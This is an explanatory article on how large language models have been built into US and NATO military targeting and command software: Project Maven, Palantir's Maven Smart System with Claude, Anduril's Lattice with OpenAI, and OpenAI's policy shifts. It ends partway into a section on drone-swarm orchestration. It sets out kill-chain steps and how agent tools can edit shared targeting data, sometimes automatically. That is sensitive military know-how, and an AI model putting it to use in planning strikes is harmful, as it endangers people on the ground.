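# Large language models in military targeting and command platforms since 2024

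## How military targeting software worked before language models

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces text, code or commands in response to open-ended input. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are the best-known examples. Since 2024, armed forces, especially those of the United States, have connected these models to the software they use to find targets, plan operations and read intelligence.

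Military targeting software used AI long before it used language models. The older systems were made of specialized programs that each did one job, such as detecting vehicles in drone video or ranking the aircraft that could reach them. A language model is general-purpose, so it can be used for many tasks that nobody separately built or tested it for. This raises the question of whether the limits of the specialized programs helped keep the older systems safe, and whether a general-purpose model removes those limits. Much of the evidence comes from officials, companies that sell the software, and people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

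### The targeting cycle

The US Air Force divides the pursuit of an unplanned target into six steps, which officers also call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The wording of the first four dates from 1996, when the Air Force chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, predicted that it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). "Engage" and "assess" were added later. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* contains the current definitions. Planners usually handle a fixed target, such as a bunker, more slowly, over three or four days, but the work is essentially the same.

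In a hypothetical case, a surveillance drone is filming a road in a war zone when a truck carrying a missile launcher drives out of a wood.

In the find step, a person or a program notices the launcher. Here an image classifier, a program that labels what a picture contains, processes the video frame by frame, draws a box around the truck and attaches the label "missile launcher" with a score of, say, 0.87. At this point the launcher is only a potential target.

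Fixing the launcher means confirming what it is and locating it precisely enough for a weapon. Other sensors turn to the same stretch of road and deliver a radar return and an intercepted radio signal. A track correlator, which compares reports by position, time and movement, calculates whether these and the original report belong to one vehicle or several. In the track step, the same program links each new sighting to the last as the truck drives off, and a map display shows its moving symbol alongside friendly units and protected sites. If the truck disappears under a bridge and the track breaks, the staff may have to fix or even find the launcher again.

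Most of the judgment happens in the target step. Officers check the launcher against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement (standing orders on when troops may use force), and they estimate the harm to civilians nearby. A ranking program lists the aircraft and artillery that could hit the launcher. Maven Smart System (MSS) is an American targeting platform built by the software company Palantir. Its users compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. A person with the required authority then approves or rejects the strike. According to the Air Force doctrine, the target step can be the longest of the six.

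Engaging the launcher requires a final confirmation that it is hostile, after which the order goes to the weapon's operator. To assess the result, an analyst uses new drone imagery to judge whether the launcher needs a second strike.

For a long time, people carried results from one program to the next. CSIS reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled in March 2026 that the work had taken "about eight or nine systems", with humans moving detections between them by hand. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army developed MSS, describes the manual process as inefficient and open to error at every stage. The handovers took time, but they also meant that a person looked at what the last program had produced.

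### Two kinds of model

An image classifier takes only a grid of pixels as input and returns scores over a fixed list of labels. In July 2017 the list for Project Maven, the Pentagon program that brought such classifiers to the battlefield, had 38 classes of objects, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. A classifier can make few mistakes other than leaving an object unmarked or giving it the wrong label, as it might with a school bus if the list has no entry for buses.

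To train a classifier, people label images by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels match theirs. Maven's first training sets required more than 150,000 hand-labelled images because the program had to handle many altitudes, viewing angles and image resolutions (Allen 2017, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*).

A language model accepts any text (many current ones also accept images) and returns text, one word fragment at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment in web pages, books and computer code, then train it further on examples of good answers. It has no fixed list of permitted outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, a realistic order of magnitude, there are 100,000^200, or 10^1000, possible replies of 200 fragments. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but the sensible ones include weather summaries, orders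 to open fire and reports of missile launchers that do not exist.

Language models can hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent output that is false or unsupported by the input. Image classifiers also make mistakes, but an analyst can check a classifier's label against the image, while a hallucinated sentence may have no image to check it against.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. This makes invention less likely, but the model can still misstate what the documents contain. An agent is a language model that takes several steps by itself and can call other software. From one request, it might search a database, compute a route and draft an order. Letting an agent call the strike-ranking program connects an open-ended system to a specialized one.

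MSS runs on classified networks, which armed forces use for secret material and keep separate from the public internet. A commercial model needs separate approval and a good deal of engineering before it can run there, and outsiders then can't see how it is used. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that no company can see the full use of its tools in a classified setting.

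### Three tests of narrowness

A system is narrow to the degree that it meets three conditions:

1. It accepts only a limited kind of input.
2. It can give only a limited set of outputs.
3. It has one stated task, and somebody has tested it on that task and recorded the results.

Maven's classifier accepts only images and returns boxes, scores and labels from a predefined list. However, it accepts any image, including images unlike those in its training data. Probasco found that soldiers who worked with the Maven Smart System noticed one algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026) that the classifiers the Americans first used over Ukraine in 2022 were not ready for snow or tanks.

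The U.S. Department of Defense's founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gives the software's task as detecting objects in drone video, classifying them and raising alerts. Reported results were uneven. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing the news site Defense One, gives an accuracy of about 80 percent for people, vehicles and buildings a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports that the early detections were wrong more than half the time. In other tests, the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. The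 figures come from different settings, and "accuracy" may mean the share of objects found in one case and the share of correct alarms in another, so they do not form a trend. They show that the software was tested, but not that it classified objects well.

A chatbot fails the first two tests by design, because the user can type or upload anything and may get any text back. The third is less clear-cut. Developers do test their models, often on thousands of questions, but the range of possible questions is unbounded, so an officer who asks where a launcher is most likely to be hidden may be asking something on which nobody has scored the model. Language models also vary in how narrow they are. One that can only answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" to one fixed question about a report is much narrower than a chatbot.

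A narrow system is arguably safer for several reasons. Because its inputs and outputs are limited, testers can collect a fair sample of the inputs it will receive and measure its error rate. Its mistakes take a familiar form, so the person at the next step knows what to look for. A mistake also goes no further until somebody passes it on, since a program that can only draw boxes cannot write a strike order. And whoever commissions the system can choose a task in which errors do little harm. According to Allen, before Maven began, AI experts advised the Pentagon to look for a narrowly defined problem with plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Counting cars in drone footage met these criteria.

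### Project Maven from 2017 to 2023

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work signed the memo founding Project Maven on 26 April 2017, and Marine Colonel Drew Cukor ran the project. That July, Cukor told an audience that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon. But according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, he and his backers had intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. If she is right, the program always had broader aims than its narrow first component suggested.

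The first deployment, in Somalia, went badly. The classifier processed each frame of video separately, so a box would appear on an object, vanish in the next frame and come back, Manson told Hendrix. The analysts found the flicker so distracting that they stopped using the software. A specialist sent by the project persuaded them to try again, and opinions began to shift when the algorithm marked someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen.

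Google was supposed to supply both the classifiers and the interface, which would be similar to Google Earth but designed for war. In 2018 its employees found out about the contract and protested, and the company decided not to renew it. Kraus notes that Google's algorithms kept supporting operations in Afghanistan until the contract ran out in 2019, and that another firm then maintained them until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and stopped the work.

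Cukor took the idea for the interface to Palantir, whose data software he had helped bring to Afghanistan in 2011. Palantir's prototype beat its rivals and became Maven Smart System. In 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps started testing it for targeting, and in a live-fire exercise at what is now Fort Bragg, a rocket destroyed a tank that an AI program had located and identified. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes this as a first for the Army. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used Maven to pass the Ukrainians possible targets, called "points of interest". Kraus reports that it passed on 267 on the busiest day.

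According to Probasco, by 2024 the corps could match the best American targeting cell of the Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in that cell. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and the study relies heavily on interviews with people who built or used the system, so the ratio is better evidence that the system saved a lot of labor than that the work was equally good.

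Manson gives a less flattering account of the human role. She told Hendrix that MSS's developers counted six points in their decision cycle at which a human took part. With the software, she said, computers were replacing humans at three of these points, and the human was becoming a supervisor at another. The commander still made the final decision to strike. In a passage that Kraus quotes, one officer described his part in reviewing detections as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson's reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024, and her book deals mainly with computer vision. Specialized components apparently reduced human review without a chatbot.

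The public first saw a chatbot in this role in spring 2023. On 19 April Palantir's chief technology officer brought up language models before a Senate subcommittee (Sankar 2023, *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity*). Six days later the company released a video of its new Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects language models to a customer's private data and software. The date comes from Straight Arrow News' *New AI platform can create military battle plans using classified networks*.

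Vice's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars* describes a video in which an operator watching eastern Europe receives an alert that an enemy is massing equipment near friendly forces. In DeepLearning.AI's account, *A Military Chatbot Can Create Battle Plans*, the operator then types a request for a surveillance drone, and its video confirms that a tank is there. He asks for three courses of action, the military term for plan options that specify who does what, where, when and with which means. The chatbot offers a fighter jet, long-range artillery or an infantry team with shoulder-launched missiles. The options go up the chain of command, the commander picks the infantry, and the system generates a battle plan with a route to the tank. The commander also has a specialist jam the tank's communications.

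The specialized programs remained in place. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) reports Palantir's claim that AIP connected language models with existing military models for computer vision, for matching weapons to targets and for simulation. But the operator now reached these programs through one chat window, and a language model drafted the plan, which had been staff officers' work. A program that ranks the artillery above the jet cannot write three plans and the route for one of them.

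AI News' *Palantir demos how AI can be used in the military* (2023) reported that Palantir also advertised security features that let customers define what the models can do. CSIS classes the video as an illustration of capabilities that Palantir was planning in April 2023. Anthropic's Claude was the first language model to reach MSS itself, after a partnership that Palantir announced in November 2024.

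## Claude inside Palantir's Maven Smart System

### The partnership of November 2024

In November 2024, three American companies, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS), announced that they would make Claude available on a classified network. According to their press release, which Palantir published, Anthropic supplied the Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 model families. Palantir supplied AIP, the application for using the models, and a computing environment that the Defense Information Systems Agency had accredited at Impact Level 6. AWS supplied the underlying cloud and SageMaker, its service for running machine-learning models. Impact Level 6 systems can hold information up to "secret", one step below top secret, according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS*.

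The companies said that Claude would help officials process large amounts of data, find patterns, review documents and make better-informed decisions in urgent situations, and that officials would keep their authority to decide. They did not mention Maven or targeting. The only result they cited came from an American insurer, which had automated much of its underwriting with 78 agents built on AIP and Claude, cutting a two-week process to three hours.

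Anthropic's terms of service explicitly permitted using Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and give advance warning of possible military activities, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and Palantir bring AI model Claude to US defense sector*. These are tasks for intelligence analysts, but MSS users analyze intelligence and select targets in the same application and on the same map, so a model brought in for analysis is very close to the targeting.

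CSIS reports that Anthropic was the first developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to deploy on classified networks. Claude had powered the language functions of MSS up to the time of CSIS's 2026 explainer. The Pentagon renewed and expanded its work with Anthropic in July 2025, but later fell out with the company and set about removing Claude. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, then complained that his department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily activate other models.

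### From data feeds to the language model

MSS is built in layers, and AIP, with the language model, is the top one.

The lowest layer is data feeds. Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 distinct sources in MSS in 2024, according to CSIS, which cites Manson's reporting. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications among the sources. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, adds troop records, logistics and supply chain status.

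Image classifiers and other specialized detection programs still find the objects in these feeds. Under a 2022 division of labor, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery for the US government, produced the computer-vision models. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the MSS licenses and managed the text functions. Detections appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen, and analysts remain responsible for checking the labels.

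Above them is Palantir's data layer, which the company calls the Ontology. It stores information as objects, each with a type, some properties and links to other objects. Examples in Palantir's commercial manuals include a customer order and a distribution center. In MSS, a missile launcher would presumably be an object with a position, a time of last sighting and a link to the drone video in which it appeared. Users see what Palantir, in documents quoted by CSIS, calls "a live, synchronized view of the Battlespace", so a change one user makes to an object can appear on everyone else's screen.

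AIP connects the language model to these objects. According to *Blocks*, a page of Palantir's commercial manual, a model can access only what its builder specifically provides, so it depends on the layers below. If a classifier labels a school bus as a launcher and an analyst accepts the label, the model receives an object of the type "launcher" with coordinates. Unless somebody also supplies the image, the model has no way to detect the mistake and may well produce a fluent paragraph about the launcher's likely purpose.

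The language model in AIP is replaceable, and commercial customers choose one from a catalog. *A Military Chatbot Can Create Battle Plans* reports that Palantir's 2023 video used Dolly, Flan-T5 and GPT-NeoX. All three were fairly small models that anyone could download. Far fewer models are available on classified networks, which is how Claude became the only one in MSS.

### Four tools

Much of what outsiders know about the language tools in MSS comes from unpublished Palantir documents, which CSIS reviewed and quoted in short phrases. Palantir's published manuals for the commercial version of AIP describe tools with nearly the same names in nearly the same words, so the military tools are probably the commercial ones under another label. The manuals can't show how a particular command has set up its tools.

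Maven Threads lets users work with documents they upload. CSIS quotes a description of it as a tool for "a variety of tasks and ad hoc analyses", and the same phrase appears in Palantir's *AIP Threads*. In the commercial version, which Palantir still labels a beta, a user drags PDF files into a window and asks for an answer, a summary or a comparison. This also works across languages. Palantir suggests using it for intelligence reports and mission briefings, as well as equipment manuals and parental leave policies. In the company's example, the answer cites the original document, so an analyst can check it. Threads is a very general tool, since it takes any document and any question and needs no technical setup.

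Maven Agent Studio gives users assistants equipped with their organization's own information and tools. Palantir has since renamed the commercial version, as *AIP Chatbot Studio* notes. A builder writes the assistant's instructions, selects its data and decides which tools the model may use. Palantir's *Tools* lists six current types, which let the model look up objects, call functions, edit objects, change a value in the application on the user's screen, trigger operations in other Palantir applications, or pause and ask the user for clarification. An assistant with only the lookup tool can read the shared picture of the battlefield, and adding the editing tool lets it change that picture.

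Maven Logic is a no-code tool for building functions that use a language model. In the commercial version, Palantir's *AIP Logic*, users build a function by chaining blocks together. One block might ask the model a question, the next might apply a fixed if-then rule to the answer, and a loop might repeat both steps for every item on a list. A staff officer could, for instance, build a function that has the model extract the condition of any bridge mentioned in a new patrol report, then enters the result in the bridge's record.

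Such a function can be fairly narrow. The builder fixes the instructions and can limit the output, for example to true or false. Palantir's *AIP features* also describes a testing tool, AIP Evals, that lets builders set up test cases, compare models and see how much results vary between runs. A true-or-false function about bridges, tested on a few hundred old patrol reports, would come close to passing all three tests of narrowness, even if it used Claude.

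But Palantir presents the testing as an option for builders, not a condition for releasing a function, and CSIS does not name AIP Evals among the tools in MSS. Test results can also go out of date without anyone noticing. By default, an assistant uses the latest version of any function it calls, and builders can replace the language model in many functions at once. An error rate measured with the old model would then no longer apply.

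Machine-Assisted Disclosure is a tool for sharing intelligence with allies. Before American officers can give a report to a partner country, somebody has to check it against foreign disclosure policy, a notoriously slow process. The tool provides one portal for tracking the policy, processing requests and automatically sending releasable products to partner networks. It includes what Palantir calls an "LLM-powered policy library". The phrase suggests that officers can ask the language model about the rules, but it doesn't establish that the model decides what is releasable. The difference matters because a wrong decision could expose a secret or keep a warning from an ally.

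A Pentagon spokesperson has confirmed some of this in general terms, saying that MSS can sift through large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA until 2025, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer vision detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Analysts cannot check an interpretation of intent against an image, as they can with a detection.

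The evidence for more ambitious uses consists of demonstrations. In March 2026 Palantir published examples in which MSS received detections from another company's AI system and from drone sensors. An AIP agent then answered questions about the external system's detections and, in the drone example, recommended next steps. These examples show that the connections can work, but not that any headquarters relies on them. CSIS also thinks the government may use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write MSS software. Neither the government nor its contractors have said whether it does.

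### One question, from the analyst to the target list

In this invented example, an analyst at a regional headquarters is responsible for a sector with several enemy missile launchers. A colleague has built an assistant in Agent Studio, and she asks it which launchers have moved in the past 48 hours and what could reach them. The mechanics come from Palantir's commercial manuals.

AIP sends the model her question, the colleague's instructions and a list of the tools it may use. The model can only write a request, such as "find all objects of the type launcher in this area whose position has changed since Tuesday", because it cannot open a database itself. AIP carries out the request with the analyst's own permissions and adds the results to the model's input. The results include only the object types and properties that the colleague made available. In this example, the request returns three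 launchers.

The model has to call other software to find out what could reach the three launchers. According to Palantir, an assistant can call any function on the platform once a builder has given it access. It could presumably pass the launchers to the strike-ranking program in MSS, though neither CSIS nor the manuals establish that any command has connected an assistant to that program. In one mode the model calls its tools one at a time, and in another, which only some models support, it can call several at once.

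The model then answers that three launchers have moved and that two jets could reach the nearest in fourteen minutes. The analyst can open a view of the reasoning behind the answer, which is worth doing because some errors can't be seen in the answer itself. For example, if the model had searched for movements in the past 24 hours instead of 48, the list might omit a fourth launcher with no sign that anything was missing. With an older search form, she would have entered the 48-hour period herself.

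So far the model has written only to her screen. If she tells the assistant to nominate the nearest launcher as a target, and the builder has given it a suitable editing tool, the model can also write to the shared data. The builder sets the edit to run automatically or only after the user confirms it. In a thread on Palantir's user forum, *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?*, a respondent explains that with the manual setting, the agent fills in the form and the user can correct it before approving. With the automatic setting, the agent makes the change based on its instructions and what the user typed. Maven Logic probably offers the same choice, since its commercial counterpart can apply edits automatically or hold them for human review.

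This step can also expose secret information. Palantir warns that some of its access controls, those that hide particular rows and columns of data, apply to what the model reads but not to what it writes. If the analyst has clearance for a report from a secret informant and the assistant summarizes it in the launcher's record, a colleague without that clearance might be able to read the summary. Palantir advises customers to add classification markings that stay with the data as it moves.

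After a target is nominated, the armed forces' own rules still require a person to approve it. A user then selects an aircraft and orders the strike in MSS. But Rozouvan, who talked to Palantir representatives in May 2026, reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of the platform can be automated so that a person approves the target and the system then connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet. Rozouvan's account concerns the platform in general and does not attribute this automation to a language model. With such automation, however, target approval could be the only point at which a person can stop the process, and the information that person sees may include text written by a language model.

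### Claims about speed and volume

The boldest claim about language models in MSS comes from an unnamed NGA official who, according to CSIS, told Manson that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, the two gains would make targeting fifty times faster. The headline of *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, Hvylya's second-hand summary of an extract from Manson's book, implies the same ratio.

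CSIS does not report what the official counted or how. "Targeting speed" could mean the time from detection to strike or the number of targets a staff can process in a day, and a tool might improve one much more than the other. It is also unclear how much each part of MSS contributed. Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If software made the gathering instantaneous and changed nothing else, the same work would go about 33 times faster. Much of the gain could therefore come from the data layer rather than from either type of AI.

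To isolate the language model's contribution, researchers would have to give comparable staffs the same targets, some with the model and some without it, and compare both errors and time taken. None of the public claims rests on such a comparison. Probasco's finding that a much smaller targeting cell could match an older one comes from exercises held before Claude was added to MSS. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war with Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026). CSIS writes that MSS can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a May 2026 talk that his office tests its algorithms diligently, but Breaking Defense's account of the talk contains no test results.

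Officials say MSS processes about 6 million pages of text a day for intelligence and operations, Terrill reported in Military Times. A page of ordinary prose is very roughly 700 tokens, or word fragments, so 6 million pages would be about 4 billion tokens. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that usage at one point reached about 20 billion tokens in a day. The two figures are compatible, but both come from the same department. "Processes" might also include pages that a search program merely indexed.

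Neither figure is evidence that the output was correct. Reading 6 million pages at two minutes a page would take 25,000 people a full eight-hour day, so nobody can be checking the summaries against all of the text behind them. At best, analysts check a sample or open the sources that look important, but a summary doesn't point them to the source of anything it leaves out.

### Spread through the American forces and NATO

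MSS was already growing when Claude was added. In September 2024 the Army Research Laboratory gave Palantir a contract worth up to $99.8 million over five years to extend access across the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps. By May 2025 the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users. That month the Pentagon, citing growing demand, raised the ceiling of its contract with Palantir to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

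James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said at a conference on 22 September 2026 that Maven had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the increase to the war with Iran. Palantir claims that the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. At that rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would have grown to about 50,000 in January 2026 and about 127,000 in September, which roughly matches the official counts. None of these figures distinguish people who use the language tools from people who only look at the map.

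The Marine Corps illustrates how loosely such numbers can describe actual use. In September 2025 it announced a license that would give all Marines access (U.S. Marine Corps, *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2025). Terrill reports, however, that that license covered only certain commands and only the military's secret-level network. About 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before a training summit in August 2026. A broader license took effect on 1 October 2026 and covers every command, including the reserves. An unnamed source told Vincent that it provides access at the unclassified, secret and top secret levels. The Pentagon, Palantir and the Marine Corps did not immediately answer Vincent's question about its cost.

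The Pentagon has also made MSS harder to cancel. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed officials in a memo to make it a program of record, an approved acquisition program with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. He argued that this would provide "stable funding", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), which also reports that every American combatant command already used the system. The imagery side of Maven, at the NGA, had become a program of record in 2023, according to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir expands Maven Smart System*.

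Feinberg's memo put the Chief Digital and AI Office in charge of MSS and called for AI-enabled decision-making to become the "cornerstone" of the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the services. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had found that the Pentagon lacked a framework for this plan and had yet to track progress toward concrete goals. For 2027 the Pentagon has requested a combined $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network, a second battle-management platform. CSIS does not break down the figure.

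Both the number of users and the range of tasks are growing. Harper reports that Stanley told the September conference he now wants to connect supply chains and procurement to the same data. Each new group of users asks more kinds of questions that somebody would have to test.

NATO bought its own version of Maven soon after the Americans began using Claude. Its communications agency completed the purchase on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). In a statement quoted by DefenseScoop, NATO listed large language models among the system's applications and targeting among its purposes. Neither NATO nor Palantir disclosed the terms.

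That spring, a NATO official told Janes that Maven would appear at the alliance's 2025 interoperability exercise but, for technical reasons, would not be officially tested there alongside other systems. Staff trained on the system in August, and the alliance planned to use it in its exercise Steadfast Duel later that year as a step toward full operational capability (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System*, 2025). In March 2026, the deputy commander of NATO's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, said the headquarters would begin integrating the software in April or May (Rozouvan, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*, 2026).

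NATO is also adding software from other companies. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) describes an open design in which users can add outside analytical tools while everyone works from the same data. In 2026 the alliance's innovation program chose ten European prototypes from 425 applications for integration, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications. If NATO's version works like the one in Palantir's March demonstration, a language model will also be able to read the output of these programs, and users will be able to query them all through the same chat window.

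## Anduril and OpenAI: language models near drones and air defense

### The December 2024 agreement

On 4 December 2024, a month after Anthropic's deal with Palantir, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American defense company founded in 2017 that makes drones and command software. Palantir's users mostly use Claude to read reports and draft text, while Anduril's customers include soldiers who may have about a minute to stop an incoming drone.

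Anduril and OpenAI formed their partnership to protect American and allied troops from drones and other aerial threats, according to their joint release, which ASDNews reprinted as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). OpenAI's models would train on Anduril's data about these threats and operations against them. The models would then condense urgent data, reduce operators' workload and give them a better picture of the situation. But the companies promised only to "explore" how models could do this, and named no product or delivery date.

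An Anduril spokesperson told Defense One (2024) that a language model could help turn battlefield data into something operators and analysts can use. Defense One suggested this use might be linked to Anduril's new $100 million Pentagon contract for quickly collecting and organizing such data.

### From a radar echo to an interceptor

The models were to work with Lattice, Anduril's command-and-control software. Oracle (2024), which offers Lattice on its cloud, says the software can run anywhere from a data center to the "tactical edge", meaning computers close to the fighting. Lattice combines many data streams in one three-dimensional display.

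When a small drone approaches a base, a radio receiver can pick up its control signal, a radar can record its echo and a camera can film it. Cranny-Evans (2024) explains that the radio signal alone may reveal a drone but not its type. With cameras and radar as well, the defenders can shoot the drone down or jam its control link.

Combining these reports is called sensor fusion. A track correlator matches the reports to one object, as with the missile launcher on the road. The software then keeps a track, a continuously updated record of the object's position, speed, heading and likely type. A tracking filter predicts the object's next position, then corrects its estimate when a new measurement arrives.

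The last job is tasking, in which the software sends commands to other machines. It might turn a camera toward the track, aim a jammer or, on the operator's order, launch an interceptor. The interceptor's own guidance program then corrects its course many times a second.

The US Army selected Lattice for counter-drone operations in November 2025, after the software brought down its targets in live-fire intercepts, according to OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025). These intercepts are not evidence that OpenAI's models help, because detection, tracking and guidance can all work without a language model.

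### What a language model can do in a minute

A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers about 28 meters a second. If the radar first detects it two kilometers away, the defenders have 72 seconds before it arrives. Suppose a language model takes four seconds to write a 150-word summary. An operator who reads 240 words a minute needs another 38 seconds to read it. By then the drone is just over 800 meters away. A one-line alert giving the drone's type, direction and time to arrival would take a few seconds to read. By contrast, an MSS analyst planning a strike on a bunker can spend several minutes on the same 150 words and then open the sources.

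The data are different too, since a track is mostly numbers in a fixed format rather than documents. A tracking filter can calculate a drone's next position almost instantly and estimate its own error. A language model would be slower and probably worse at this.

Fewer steps also separate the model's output from the use of a weapon. In MSS, a misleading summary of a missile launcher still has to get through target nomination, legal checks and strike approval. A counter-drone operator might read an alert and order an interception from the same screen. If the alert describes a friendly helicopter as a hostile drone, the operator may be the only person able to catch the error.

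This suggests leaving detection, fusion, tracking and guidance to specialized software and using a language model where people have to read, write or speak. The model could summarize twenty simultaneous alerts in two lines, compare a track with a written flight schedule, draft the report afterwards, or turn an operator's words into commands for Lattice. Anduril's comment to Defense One is consistent with this division of tasks, but the joint release does not specify one.

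Training on Anduril's data could teach a model a lot about drones, but it would not make the model narrow unless Anduril also limited the model's inputs and outputs.

The joint release documents no fielded product, and neither does *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), a later report by Manson for Bloomberg, carried by the Los Angeles Times, that looks back at the partnership. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American military programs that use language models, or probably do, up to July 2025, and does not include the counter-drone work. Its absence is weak evidence, because the list covers decision-support contracts and could easily omit a component inside an air-defense product.

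### The "defensive" limit

Until January 2024, OpenAI's policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses, which would have ruled out the partnership. The Intercept reported that the company had removed the wording, and OpenAI then announced at Davos that it would provide the Pentagon with cybersecurity tools, according to Futurism. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) treats the deletion as part of a wider turn toward defense contracts.

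OpenAI kept some prohibitions, writing in October 2024 that nobody could use its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons (OpenAI, 2024). Read literally, the ban on destroying property is hard to reconcile with helping to shoot down drones, but OpenAI evidently read it differently. A spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the Anduril deal complied with its policies and did not involve "systems designed to harm others" (quoted in Futurism). The company also said that the partnership was specifically for defense against unmanned drones.

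OpenAI justified its military work by arguing that democracies should lead in AI, which could help them protect people and deter adversaries. It said that its product policy and national security teams reviewed each proposed use. In their joint release, OpenAI and Anduril also cited the race with China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the partnership would protect American military personnel.

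Within hours of the announcement, some OpenAI employees raised ethical concerns on an internal forum and asked for more transparency, according to Washington Post reporting quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI*. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* reports that they doubted whether OpenAI could confine the technology to drone defense, and asked how the company would prevent its use against aircraft with people on board.

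They had reason to ask, since the release listed "legacy manned platforms" as well as drones among the threats. A model that summarizes radar tracks of drones can also summarize those of a crewed helicopter. Only a contract, or software that filters the model's inputs, would restrict it to drones. Staff objections continued as OpenAI's military work grew. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of its robotics team, resigned over a later Pentagon agreement, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports.

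By July 2026 OpenAI no longer defended the line between defense and offense that it had drawn for Anduril. Its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* rejects a categorical distinction between the two, on the grounds that the same capability can serve either. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed", though it requires extra scrutiny. People must exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, but they can set the type of target, the area and the time limit in advance instead of deciding on every action. The principles cover current and future partnerships, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), though neither document mentions Anduril.

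### Spoken orders for drone swarms

By then, OpenAI's technology had appeared in an openly offensive project. On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Navy launched a $100 million contest for an "orchestrator". The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes this as software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch input into instructions for machines. The software is meant to save labor, because each drone currently needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks, as Breaking Defense (2026) explains.

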